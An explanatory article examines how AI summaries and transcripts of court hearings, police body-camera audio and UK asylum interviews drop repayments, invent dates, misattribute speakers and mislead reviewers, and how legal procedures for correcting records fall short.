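One of the paper's two worked cases began with an IOU for 190,000, dated 31 February 2013. (The paper prints dollar signs, but the sums are presumably in yuan.) The lender told the court that he had transferred only 184,700 because he had kept back the first month's interest. He said the parties had agreed orally on 3% monthly interest, and that the borrower had paid 5,700 a month for 13 months.

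The judge explained that a lender may not deduct interest in advance, so the principal was 184,700. The IOU mentioned no interest, so the judge treated the loan as interest-free and the monthly payments as repayments of principal. The finding therefore rests on this calculation:

13 × 5,700 = 74,100

184,700 − 74,100 = 110,600

In the summary by PEGASUS without the extra tasks, the borrower took 190,000 for one month and "did not return the loan". Anyone who relied on it would think he still owed 190,000, which is 79,400 (72%) more than the court found. The summary left out payments of 74,100 and included 5,300 that the lender never handed over. It also shortened the loan from a year to a month, which would make the borrower look eleven months further overdue.

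The sentence "did not return the loan" reflects the lender's view that the payments were interest and that the borrower had returned none of the principal. It misleads because the summary omits the payments. If the summary had mentioned them, a reader who knew the rule about unwritten interest could still have reached the right figure. A summarizer that treats interest payments as background can therefore leave out repayments worth two-fifths of the loan without writing anything the lender would call false.

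The borrower could not easily correct this because he did not come to court. The lender suing him was the only party at the hearing who could mention the borrower's payments. The lender did mention them, but the summary left them out.

### The figures in the hearing don't agree either

Even a perfect summary of this hearing would have left the judge with arithmetic to check. The lender agreed that he had withheld 5,700, which is 3% of 190,000. But the three bank transfers in the judge's finding, of 58,200, 48,500 and 78,000, total 184,700, which is only 5,300 less than 190,000. If the lender made the loan in parts of 60,000, 50,000 and 80,000, he withheld exactly 3% from the first two but only 2,000 from the third, where 3% would have been 2,400. That would explain why he withheld 400 less than he said.

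The number of payments is a larger problem. The lender said the 13 months included one month's interest that he had deducted in advance. That deduction was never a payment, and the judge had already subtracted it from the principal, leaving 184,700. If the borrower made only 12 payments, the borrower had repaid 68,400 and still owed 116,300. The hearing alone doesn't settle whether there were 12 payments or 13, because the court may also have had bank records of 13 separate payments. Its finding describes monthly payments up to March 2014.

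The lender then changed his claim to 115,900, which is 190,000 less 74,100, even though the judge had just told him that the principal was 184,700. The hearing and the finding thus support several versions of the debt:

| Version | Principal | Repaid | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's finding | 184,700 | 74,100 | 110,600 |
| Lender's revised claim | 190,000 | 74,100 | 115,900 |
| Only 12 real payments | 184,700 | 68,400 | 116,300 |
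| PEGASUS summary | 190,000 | None mentioned | 190,000 |

A faithful summary would preserve these inconsistencies so the judge knows what to check. It would also keep the impossible date of 31 February. According to the finding, the parties had put the date at the end of February to make the interest easier to calculate, and the borrower hadn't noticed that February has no 31st. Changing the date to 28 February would make the IOU look more regular than it was.

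PEGASUS with the extra tasks did better in one respect. Its summary correctly stated that the hearing didn't give the outstanding principal, so a judge would know to work it out. The summary also mentioned delivery of the money and payment of interest, which the paper presents as an improvement. But it gave the amount delivered as 188,000 and the interest withheld as 7,200. Neither figure appears in the printed extract of the hearing, and together they come to more than the loan. It also gave March 2013 as the date the interest payments stopped, which is a year too early and would make a borrower who had paid for more than a year appear to have stopped almost at once.

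### An invented date and a disputed signature

The other worked case concerned a loan of 40,000 at 2% interest a month, or 800 a month. The court found that the loan began on 21 February 2013 and that the borrower had paid interest until December 2014. In the summary by PEGASUS without the extra tasks, the loan began on 31 December 2013, and after the lender's demand the defendants "have not paid any money to date". The extract of the hearing does not contain that start date, and the summary leaves out the interest payments.

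Someone who calculated the arrears from this summary would charge the borrower 9,600 for 2014, although he had already paid it. If PEGASUS had given the correct start date but still left out the payments, the overcharge to the end of 2014 would have been nearly 18,000. The invented date therefore made the overcharge smaller, which would make it harder to spot. The best clue was that the lender had claimed interest only from 1 January 2015.

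The version with the extra tasks kept the interest payments. It left out the start date but flagged it as missing, which is much better than guessing. These warnings are not always right. In another example from Gan and colleagues, the software reported that the hearing lacked the monthly interest rate, but the lender had stated it as "three cents", a literal translation of a Chinese expression for 3% a month.

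A second defendant in the 40,000 case had more to lose from the summary than the borrower did. The lender said this man had signed the IOU as guarantor, which would make him liable if the borrower didn't pay. The man replied that he had only introduced the two parties and had not signed. The judge noted the disagreement during the hearing, then found that the man had signed as guarantor. The summaries from both versions of PEGASUS included the signature as a fact.

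The judge had a reason to prefer one account, since the finding cites the loan note among its evidence and a judge can check a note for a signature. PEGASUS's input contained only the two men's conflicting statements. It probably wrote that the defendant had signed because the findings it was trained on often contain such a sentence. A faithful summary would have said that the lender alleged a guarantee and the defendant denied it.

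Both machine summaries also copied the form of a judicial finding, including the closing statement that the loan note, household registration papers and court records prove the facts above. The software was not given any of these documents as evidence. In the version without the extra tasks, the facts said to be proved include the invented start date.

### Why is a judge's finding a poor answer key?

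Judges decide cases on documents as well as on what people say in court. *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning* (2021) used 70,482 Chinese private-lending cases in which the debates averaged 950 words and the judges' summaries of the facts averaged 143. Much of the difference is ordinary condensation, but some of it comes from the judge deciding which statements to accept, since a statement counts as an identified fact in that paper only if there is convincing evidence for it. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) uses the evidence instead of the hearing to predict which facts the court will find in 657 civil cases.

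Comparing a summary with a judge's finding can therefore lower the score of a summary that is faithful to the hearing. The summary can lose marks for reporting that two people disagree about a signature when the finding settles the question, or for leaving out a date that is in the judgment but that nobody mentioned in the hearing. Gan and colleagues say that such mismatches in training also lead a model to generate incorrect details, which they tried to reduce with the missing-entity task. Annotators gave the judges' own findings only 4.25 out of 5 for factual consistency, probably because the findings contain facts that are not in the hearings.

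The finding is still a sensible target for software that drafts judgments, if the software also receives the evidence, but it is the wrong target for a record of what people said. Quebec's courts allow AI to produce only strictly descriptive summaries of testimony, so they could hardly use a model trained to decide who signed an IOU.

A summary can instead select lines from the hearing without rewriting them. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Summarization for Multi-role Debate Dialogue via Controversy Focus Mining*, took this approach to the same kind of case, arguing that a method for collecting facts from a debate should not be "creative". Their system sorts each turn under one of the disputed issues or discards it as noise. In their example, a lender says he gave the borrower 100,000 in cash at the gate of her housing development, but she says she received only 30,000. The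 system keeps both statements, so the reader can see that the payment is in dispute.

Selecting lines prevents a model from inventing a date or changing an amount, but it doesn't prevent omissions. Experts classed 71.2% of the turns in Duan and colleagues' data as noise, so the system has to discard most of its input. It could easily discard a stray remark about a monthly payment too.

### Do newer models still confuse claims with findings?

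The models in Gan and colleagues' study are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate current error rates. A current model can easily subtract 74,100 from 184,700, and it would probably also detect 13 payments that the judge had added up aloud. The public version of the data can't confirm this because Ji and colleagues replaced every number with the same placeholder to protect privacy, which makes a debt of 190,000 look identical to one of 110,600.

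In *To Judge or Not to Judge*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched court videos with judgments in 1,000 Chinese civil cases, including private loans, and transcribed the hearings by machine. They gave ten language models the parties' written arguments, a list of the evidence and the transcript, and asked them to write the facts that the court would find. In some runs, they also gave the models the "dispute focus", the short list of issues that the judge and parties had agreed to argue about.

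The list made all ten models slightly worse at matching the court's findings, lowering their scores by 0.4 to 1.7 points on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences. The models tended to set out each side's claims without deciding who was right, which Hu and colleagues call the "Clerk Trap" because recording claims is a clerk's job rather than a judge's. They suspect that training for helpfulness is partly responsible, since a balanced summary is safer than a decision that might be wrong.

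Software that records a hearing, though, should behave like a clerk. In a traffic-accident case, the plaintiff claimed medical costs of 112,361.53 yuan, and the court found that they were 112,251.53. Without the list of issues, a model stated the plaintiff's figure as a fact. With the list, it wrote that the plaintiff claimed this sum and that the defendant wanted part of it deducted. The second answer is the better account of what the parties said, although Hu and colleagues treat it as the failure. A reader of that answer would have known not to rely on the plaintiff's figure, which turned out to be 110 yuan too high.

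Their remedy has a model first list, for each disputed issue, the plaintiff's claims, the defendant's claims and the points they agree on. In a separate step, the model weighs the evidence and writes the finding. This raised GPT-4o's ROUGE-L score from 47.9 to 53.2. A court that intends to decide the facts itself could use the list alone as a summary of the hearing.

Hu and colleagues also describe a loan case in which the outcome depended on what the parties said at the hearing. The plaintiff demanded 120,000 yuan from the defendant as an unpaid loan. In court, both acknowledged they were business partners, and the defendant said the money was for the business. The judge dismissed the claim because the plaintiff had not proved there was a loan. When the researchers asked a model to decide the case from the written arguments, the court's findings of fact and the relevant laws, but without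 the transcript, it ordered the defendant to repay the full amount with interest.

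## What happens in court when the record of what was said is wrong?

The plaintiff in that dispute lost because of a few sentences spoken at the hearing. If the case had been American and the plaintiff had appealed, the appeal judges would have known about those sentences only from the transcript. American appeal judges hear no witnesses and take no new evidence. They read the transcript, the exhibits and the papers the parties filed, and they generally can't consider an exchange that is missing from all of these.

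### How a wrong line loses a case

American trial lawyers have to object to improper evidence as soon as it comes up, so that the judge can deal with it then. If a lawyer stays silent, an appeal court will usually reject the complaint unless the mistake was obvious and serious. In federal criminal appeals, the prosecution normally has to show that an error did no harm if the defence objected to it; otherwise, the defendant has to show that the error was plain and affected the outcome. Indiana's courts make an exception only for "fundamental error", which is roughly an error that made a fair trial impossible. So if a transcript omits the words "Objection, hearsay", the appeal judges will probably apply the harder test even though the lawyer objected in time.

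Errors can also make an honest witness look unreliable. Suppose a woman tells a police officer that she saw a car "just after the shop shut". The shop shut at five that day, but the summary of her interview puts the sighting at six, the usual closing time. At trial she says she saw the car at quarter past five. The defence lawyer reads out the summary and asks why her story has changed. She can answer that she never said six, but a dishonest witness could give the same answer. If the jury doesn't believe her, an appeal is unlikely to help, because appeal judges generally leave questions of credibility to those who saw the witness testify.

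In China, as in many other countries, when a party admits a fact in court, the other side normally no longer has to prove it. The man who denied signing the IOU for 40,000 as guarantor lost on that point, but the judge had the loan note to check. If his denial had been recorded as an admission, the judge would have had little reason to look at the note.

A suspect's right to a lawyer can depend on a single hedging word. American police must stop questioning a suspect who asks for a lawyer, but only if the request is clear. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided that "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was not clear enough. A summary that turned this into "Suspect asked for a lawyer" would make the rest of the interview look unlawful. A missing comma can have the opposite effect and make a clear request look ambiguous. In 2017 Louisiana's Supreme Court turned down a suspect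 who, according to court papers, had told detectives "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". One justice wrote that the reference to a "lawyer dog" was ambiguous. With a comma before "dog", or with the slang spelling "dawg", the man is plainly asking for a lawyer. *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) reports an AI error involving the same right that nearly helped a defendant, until a judge corrected it.

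A bad record can also hurt the winning side. Appeals courts have reversed or vacated convictions because of faulty digital recordings, according to ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI*. If a retrial follows, victims and witnesses may have to testify again.

### Williams v. State: the bailiff objects

The Court of Appeals of Indiana decided *Williams v. State* on 23 July 2026. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that Williams sold drugs to a man who overdosed and died. Williams had received a 40-year sentence. In a footnote, the court complained about the transcript of his trial.

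Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc.* (2026) quotes the footnote's list of errors. Typos changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections, and the court cited four examples. The transcript also got some witnesses' and lawyers' names wrong. It attributed to the trial court both the closing argument of the State (the prosecution) and a motion the State had presumably made. It attributed an objection, presumably from Williams's side, to the bailiff, the officer who keeps order in the courtroom.

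The court itself used the word "presumably." The judges had no witness to ask, so they had to infer who had objected based on who was likely to object.

Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* reports that the court did not consider the errors bad enough to impede its review of the appeal. The court's footnote quotes an earlier decision that trial records are "rarely if ever perfect". The errors probably didn't impede the review because a reader can correct most of the ones listed. Bailiffs don't object and judges don't give closing arguments for the prosecution, so a reader can tell that those labels are wrong. But the court could list only the errors it noticed, so the footnote is a poor guide to how many the transcript contained. If the transcript had swapped two witnesses who were both at the scene, the page would have looked normal.

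Simple Justice points out that lawyers are supposed to proofread transcripts, but many don't bother, and many can't remember exactly who said what. A defendant often has a new lawyer for the appeal. That lawyer wasn't at the trial and may have to ask the trial lawyer, whom the defendant has just dismissed, what was said.

Whether AI caused the errors is uncertain. The court wrote only that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript, and told those who use it to proofread the result. According to Language Log, the errors almost certainly came from speech recognition and automatic speaker labelling, and the court reporter then failed to correct them. One reader replied that some speech recognizers now contain a language model, so the court's description could be right.

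Sources disagree about who wrote the footnote. 404 Media attributes it to Judge Paul Felix, and Language Log attributes it to Judge Jeffrey L. Marchal. Felix is the more likely author, since the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *2025 Annual Report* lists him among the court's members. Language Log may have taken Marchal's name from the opinion, because Indiana's appeal opinions also name the trial judge.

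### Can a late transcript be worse than a flawed one?

Indiana's courts had been using AI transcripts on purpose for almost two years when the Williams footnote appeared. The state can commit people with a mental illness for up to 90 days if they are dangerous or gravely disabled. Pachmayr (2025), in *Involuntary Commitments, Artificial Intelligence & Expedited Appeals*, explains that an ordinary appeal took about 150 days to reach the point where the judges began writing their decision, mainly because of transcripts. By then the commitment was over, and the court might treat the appeal as moot, with nothing left to decide.

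In September 2024 the state began a two-year pilot in which a speech recognizer drafts a transcript of the hearing and a language model from the AI company Anthropic improves it. The transcript is ready within minutes. The first seven appeals took an average of 31 days, compared with 143 days for such appeals from the same county in 2023.

Some of that gain came from shorter briefs and tighter deadlines. Pachmayr, the clerk of the state's appellate courts, gives no error rate. The pilot also limits appeals to whether there was enough evidence for the commitment, so a missing objection would seldom matter, but an error in the transcript of a psychiatrist's testimony could matter a great deal. Still, even a flawless transcript doesn't help a person who is locked up for 90 days if it arrives on day 150.

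### Arbuckle v. Tanner: 39 discrepancies

*Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) describes *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, an appeal that was never decided on its merits. A father representing himself wanted to challenge an order on child support and his time with his young child. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal requires a transcript from a certified court reporter. He filed a certificate stating that he had ordered one from a transcription company, and later filed the transcript.

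Lynn Connors, a lawyer for the child's mother, discovered that the transcript was incomplete and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. The court gave him another chance. When he filed a second version, Connors compared it with a transcript she had ordered herself and found 39 discrepancies. She then contacted the transcriber named on both of his versions, who said she had neither prepared nor certified them.

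In late July 2026 the father admitted he had used several AI tools to assemble his appeal papers, but said the software had copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer without his knowledge. Justice Robin Gogan dismissed the appeal on 12 August. She wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool", because he had known he was breaking the rules and had apologized only after the lawyers caught him. He argued that he could easily obtain proper transcripts, but she refused to let him start again.

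The discrepancies may have been trivial or serious, but the dismissal didn't depend on them, since Gogan gave far more weight to the father's conduct than to anything else. But LIANS, which insures Nova Scotia's lawyers, quotes her as writing that the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record if counsel hadn't been diligent.

Connors caught the problem because she had paid for a second, independent transcript to compare with the first, and because a named person could confirm or deny the certificate. If the mother had also been representing herself, she might have had neither the money for another transcript nor any reason to suspect the first.

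### From a bad transcript to a worse summary

Both cases concern transcripts, but a summary of a transcript would repeat such errors and omit most of the oddities that reveal them. The right-hand column of this table is invented.

| In the Williams transcript | What presumably happened | What a summary might contain |
|---|---|---|
| The trial court makes a motion | The State made it | "The court raised the issue itself" |
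| The bailiff objects | Williams's side objected | Nothing, because a bailiff's remark looks unimportant |
| The trial court gives the closing argument | The State gave it | "The court found that Williams sold the drugs" |
| A typo changes a witness's answer | The witness said something else | A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning |

The worst of these errors is attributing the prosecutor's closing argument to the judge. The mistake is obvious in the full transcript, where the judge appears to spend several pages urging the jury to convict, but a one-line summary hides it and presents the prosecution's claim as the judge's finding.

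Summaries also leave out things that a transcript has to keep. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure* require a transcript to contain every word spoken, including grammatical errors, changes of thought and misstatements. The reporter must identify all speakers and mark each interruption with a dash. If the judge orders a passage struck out, both the passage and the order stay in the transcript. If nobody can make out the words, the reporter may write "inaudible", so the reader knows that something is missing. A summarizer normally discards nearly all of this, usually for good reason, because a summary is meant to be short. But appeals are often about these details. A lawyer may argue that a witness changed her mind halfway through a sentence, or that the jury should never have heard an answer that the judge later struck out.

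### Police reports written from body-camera audio

In criminal cases, the written record begins long before the trial. Some American police forces now use software that drafts officers' reports from body camera recordings. A report can influence whether prosecutors bring charges, and the officer may reread it before testifying. The police chief in Heber City, Utah, says a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026).

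The best-known error comes from Utah, although accounts disagree about where in the state. In December 2025, Heber City sergeant Rick Keel explained to a local television station, FOX 13 News, why a report claimed that an officer had turned into a frog. FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the story, citing FOX 13.

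The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) gives a different version. Heber City's police chief told the city council in late October about a frog report that he knew of through his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan. In that report the film was "Harry Potter", and a magic book also appeared and began granting wishes. West Jordan was testing such software, a product called Draft One, according to KSL's *AI revolution*. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog...* also names Draft One, but places the frog report in Heber City. There may have been two frog reports, or only one, which was attributed to Heber City as people retold the story. None of these outlets reproduces a report, so the evidence is what police officers told reporters and councillors.

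Any officer would delete the frog from the report, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, an officer who was busy at the time might have left in a line like "I've got a gun". Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, uses only the audio, so it has no picture to show that a voice is coming from a screen. Its competitor, Code Four, uses the video too. Keel's department staged a traffic stop to demonstrate Code Four for FOX 13, and Code Four's report also needed corrections.

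Axon has built some safeguards into Draft One. The software leaves prompts in the text, such as one for a description of the suspect, and the officer has to fill in or delete each one before finishing. An optional setting inserts obvious errors for the officer to find. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered that setting essential when it tried Draft One for 90 days, but found that careful checking took up much of the time the software saved, and it didn't buy the product. Heber City had the setting switched off, and its police chief hadn't known it existed. He relied on supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports, but they usually aren't at the scene, so unless they watch the video, they can check only whether a report makes sense.

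By default, a Draft One report ends with a declaration that it accurately represents the officer's recollection, even though software wrote the text from a microphone recording. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that people tend to absorb another person's observations into their own memory when they compare notes. An officer who reads the draft could later believe they remember something that only the microphone picked up, and testify to it.

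If the officer's testimony then differs from the report, the defence will want to know whether the officer changed the story or the software got it wrong. The first draft would help to answer that, but Draft One doesn't keep it. California now requires its police forces to do so. Axon's audit trail records who used the tool, when, and with which evidence, but not whether the officer or the software wrote a particular sentence. The body-camera footage is better evidence than the first draft or the audit trail, but watching it takes time. Ferguson expects defence lawyers, including public defenders who are already overworked, to have to watch it in more and more cases.

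### How do parties correct a court record?

In American federal courts, Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs corrections to the record. If the parties disagree about whether the record shows what really happened, the trial court settles the question. If something material is missing or wrong because of an error or accident, the parties can agree on a correction, or either the trial court or the appeal court can order one. The corrected record must reflect what happened, so a party can't use the rule to add evidence that the trial judge never received. Indiana has a similar rule, under which a party in a case like *Williams* could ask the trial court to correct the record to show that the defence, not the bailiff, made the objection.

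This works only if somebody notices the error and can prove it. The best proof is a recording. Without one, the trial judge has to choose between the lawyers' memories, perhaps a year after the event.

Witnesses in American depositions can check their own words earlier. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a witness or a party can ask for a review before the deposition ends. The witness then has 30 days to read the transcript and list any changes, with reasons. This right doesn't extend to a summary that a lawyer later makes from the transcript.

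Chinese civil courts have the record checked even sooner after the hearing. The clerk's record is read aloud, or the parties read it themselves, either immediately or within five days. Anyone who finds that the clerk left out or misreported their own statements can ask for a correction, and if the court refuses, it notes the request in the file. The parties then sign the record. Since 2017, Supreme People's Court rules have allowed a speech-recognition transcript to serve as the official record once the judges, the clerk and the participants have checked and signed it.

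The people who spoke are well placed to spot a wrong amount, and they check the record while they still remember the hearing. But a tired party may sign dozens of pages without reading them closely, and a signature makes an error harder to challenge later. The procedure also does little for a party who doesn't attend. In the dispute over 190,000, the borrower didn't come to court, so only the lender could have checked the passage about the borrower's payments.

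### The summary that nobody files

All these procedures apply to a document that the parties can see. Suppose a judge hears three days of evidence about a loan and writes the judgment a month later, using an automatically generated note of the hearing that leaves out one repayment. Neither party has seen the note, so neither can ask for a correction. Even if they had seen it, Rule 10(e) wouldn't help them in an American federal case, because it covers only the record on appeal. That record consists of the papers and exhibits filed in the trial court, the transcript and the list of docket entries, and doesn't include a judge's working notes.

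The borrower sees a judgment that doesn't mention the repayment. He can appeal on the ground that the evidence contradicts the judgment, if a transcript exists and he can afford to. But the appeal judges will normally defer to the trial judge's view of the facts. If the transcript includes testimony about the repayment but the judgment doesn't mention it, they may well assume that the trial judge heard the testimony and didn't believe it. They would then be mistaking the software's omission for a decision about credibility, which is the kind of decision appeal courts are least willing to overturn.

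Lawyers rely on unofficial records too. Mach describes a pilot at British Columbia's Supreme Court in which software produces a rough, uncertified transcript of a trial for lawyers to use in place of daily transcripts. A lawyer who plans the next morning's questions from this transcript could skip one because an error in it suggests that the witness has already answered. Even if the official transcript is later perfect, it won't contain the skipped question or the witness's answer.

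Readers can see that some rough transcripts are bad. During the 2023 murder trial of the South Carolina lawyer Alex Murdaugh, the defence ordered a rough transcript made from a digital recording of an earlier day. The draft was so poor that it was "not of much use", according to the ABA Journal, and the matter came up in court the next day. A judge or an official deciding an asylum claim would see no such sign that a fluent summary had left out a repayment. Showing the summary to the parties would let them object, though it would also lead to some arguments over wording.

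## What happened when officials used AI summaries of asylum interviews?

Since April 2026, the Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool has produced AI summaries of asylum interviews for officials at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. More is public about ACS than about most such tools because the ministry published an evaluation of its trial and campaigners later obtained figures on its use.

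### What an asylum interview decides

To get refugee status in Britain, people must have a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country for a reason such as religion or political opinion. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes the interview process. After a short screening interview, the applicant describes the claim in detail at a second, "substantive" interview. The Home Office usually records and transcribes this interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more.

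A caseworker, who may never have met the applicant, then decides the claim in two steps. The caseworker first decides whether the applicant probably has the characteristic they claim, such as a religion, and really fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether the applicant is reasonably likely to be persecuted if they go back.

Many applicants have no documents or witnesses to support their account, so the decision often depends on whether the caseworker believes them. A guide to asylum appeals co-written by Pickup and Nollet of the charity Asylum Aid lists discrepancies arising from Home Office interviews first among disputes about past facts. But an article from the Heinrich Böll Foundation explains that trauma can fragment memory, which can make a true story look inconsistent.

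A summary can also create a discrepancy. Suppose a man says at his screening interview that soldiers came to his house in January. At the substantive interview he says, "They came in January and went away. In March they came back and took my brother." The summary reads "Soldiers came to the house in March and took his brother." Every word of that is true, but it omits the January visit. A caseworker who compares the summary with the screening record sees two different months and may conclude that the man changed his story, even though his two accounts were consistent.

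The law allows few such omissions. The legal opinion quotes a leading case in which the judge Stephen Sedley wrote that "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it is due. A caseworker who doesn't know about a January visit can't give it any weight.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trial phases in the same two decision-making units. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used ACS and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 didn't. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a 32% saving, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49.

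Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it. They removed 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information, and those cases went ahead without AI. If the logged cases are nearly all the cases in the pilot, that was about 30 summaries. The Home Office didn't report how many of these omitted a fact, how many altered one, or whether any of the errors were material.

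It did report that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries that passed this check. The figure comes from a survey that only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered, so it probably represents six people. The Home Office excluded the second phase, in which six of 45 caseworkers replied. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Ministers and campaigners have quoted the 23%, but these percentages are too unreliable to tell us much about caseworkers in general.

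The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Errors are also harder to catch without references, because a caseworker who doubts a statement has to search the transcript for it, and one who suspects an omission may have to read all of it.

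### Did the summaries affect the decisions?

The Home Office concluded that ACS did not make decisions better or worse. Reviewers spot-checked decisions from both groups using Calibre, the ministry's quality-assurance system, and upheld a similar proportion from each.

This is weak evidence, mainly because the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered flawed. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with an expert check of every summary. A national rollout was never likely to include that check, which takes more time than the tool saves if an expert needs half an hour to compare a summary with a long transcript.

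The evaluation doesn't give the size of the dip-sample either. Even if the reviewers had assessed all 429 logged cases and sustained about half, the margin of error on the difference between the groups of 334 and 95 would be about 11 percentage points. The tool could have spoiled one decision in ten without producing a clear result, and a smaller sample could have missed an even larger effect.

There are also doubts about Calibre itself. Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, based on his inspectors' calculations from Calibre data. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile the two. Both are well below the ministry's 75% target, so it isn't very reassuring that decisions made with AI summaries are about as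 good as the rest.

The Home Office adds that when reviewers rejected decisions, none of their reasons related to the tool. But a reviewer who finds that a caseworker overlooked an arrest may not know that the summary had left it out. None of the 11 caseworkers the evaluators interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. They could also have been mistaken, because people can't easily judge the effect of a fact they didn't notice was missing.

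### The rollout

The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it closely afterwards. An MP then asked what the ministry knew about the error rates of its asylum AI. On 20 April, the responsible minister repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026). ACS went into operation a week later.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' answers and letters and responses to freedom of information requests. It identifies the model behind ACS as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's meeting summaries were highly faithful but left out most of the key facts. The Home Office has probably given the model much better instructions than the single line used in that test, but it has refused to publish them,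 so outsiders can't tell how much they help.

### 45 failures in 203 summaries

Home Office experts checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed, which leaves 19 unexplained.

Summaries that failed or that the experts flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If the second review is final, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15%. If all 45 original failures were among the 56, the second review did not confirm at least 15 of them. The ministry's experts seem to disagree about what makes a summary unacceptable.

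The published accounts don't explain how the Home Office chose the 203 summaries. If it chose them at random, the failure rate at first review for all ACS summaries was probably between 17% and 28%. If the experts picked ones that looked suspicious, or took them all from one office, the figures could be far from the overall rate.

Open Rights Group also reports that the experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated in those months. This figure is less certain because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) gives the 0.3% as a share of an estimated 70,000 cases. Illingworth gets the same total by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. But ACS started on 27 April, so it ran for only about three of those months, which raises the share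 to 0.4%. Some of the cases the Home Office handles in a month may also not include a new interview to summarise, so the share could be higher still. If the tool wrote 20,000 summaries, for example, the experts checked 1%.

Checking a small share of the summaries can still give a reliable failure rate, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size. But the small share matters to applicants, because a check can help only the people whose summaries reviewers check. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were unfit for use, that would be 3,000 summaries, of which the second review found 30.

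### Is 22% worse than 9%?

The later failure rates are higher than the pilot's, significantly so according to Open Rights Group, but the checkers applied different tests.

| | 2024 pilot | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203, chosen by an undisclosed method |
| Reasons to fail a summary | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
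| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second |

Illingworth quotes a Home Office disclosure that describes the later test. The experts' form has five criteria, including "relevance", which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. But a low relevance score can't make a summary fail, so a summary that omitted a material fact could have failed in 2024 and passed in 2026. An accurate summary that would have passed in 2024 might also fail now because it isn't useful. Both tests cover factual errors, but the Home Office hasn't published a separate rate for those in either period, so nobody can say whether the tool has become more or less accurate.

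The 2026 test is poorly suited to asylum claims. An expert would presumably fail a summary that described an applicant's politics and journey but left out that the police had tortured her, because it would be useless for understanding the case. But the summary that left out the soldiers' January visit would probably pass, because it is consistent with the transcript and gives a fair idea of the claim. That omission could still lead officials to disbelieve the man.

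Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. The experts found at least 30 bad summaries among just 203, so caseworkers evidently don't notice most of the faults or don't report them.

### The Home Office's reply

In April an MP asked how the ministry would make sure that inaccurate or incomplete summaries didn't reach caseworkers. Norris replied that the tool can't decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding one. The ministry's routine quality checks also cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted in support of the claim. Norris didn't describe any check of the summaries before caseworkers use them.

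If caseworkers read the whole transcript carefully, an omission from the summary should do little harm. But the 23 minutes that the tool saved came from transcript review, and Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes slightly too far, because people can read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and some caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. The evaluation doesn't report how thoroughly caseworkers read the transcripts, so it can't show how much of the time was saved by skipping parts of them.

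Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. Even a caseworker who reads both may start with "Soldiers came to the house in March" in the summary and then miss the earlier visit in the transcript.

Caseworkers also have strong reasons to hurry. In Tuckett's 2025 survey, 84% of the 252 respondents thought senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% thought managers prioritised quality. In the year or so to May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months. His inspectors also found evidence that staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, so an instruction to read everything may not be enough.

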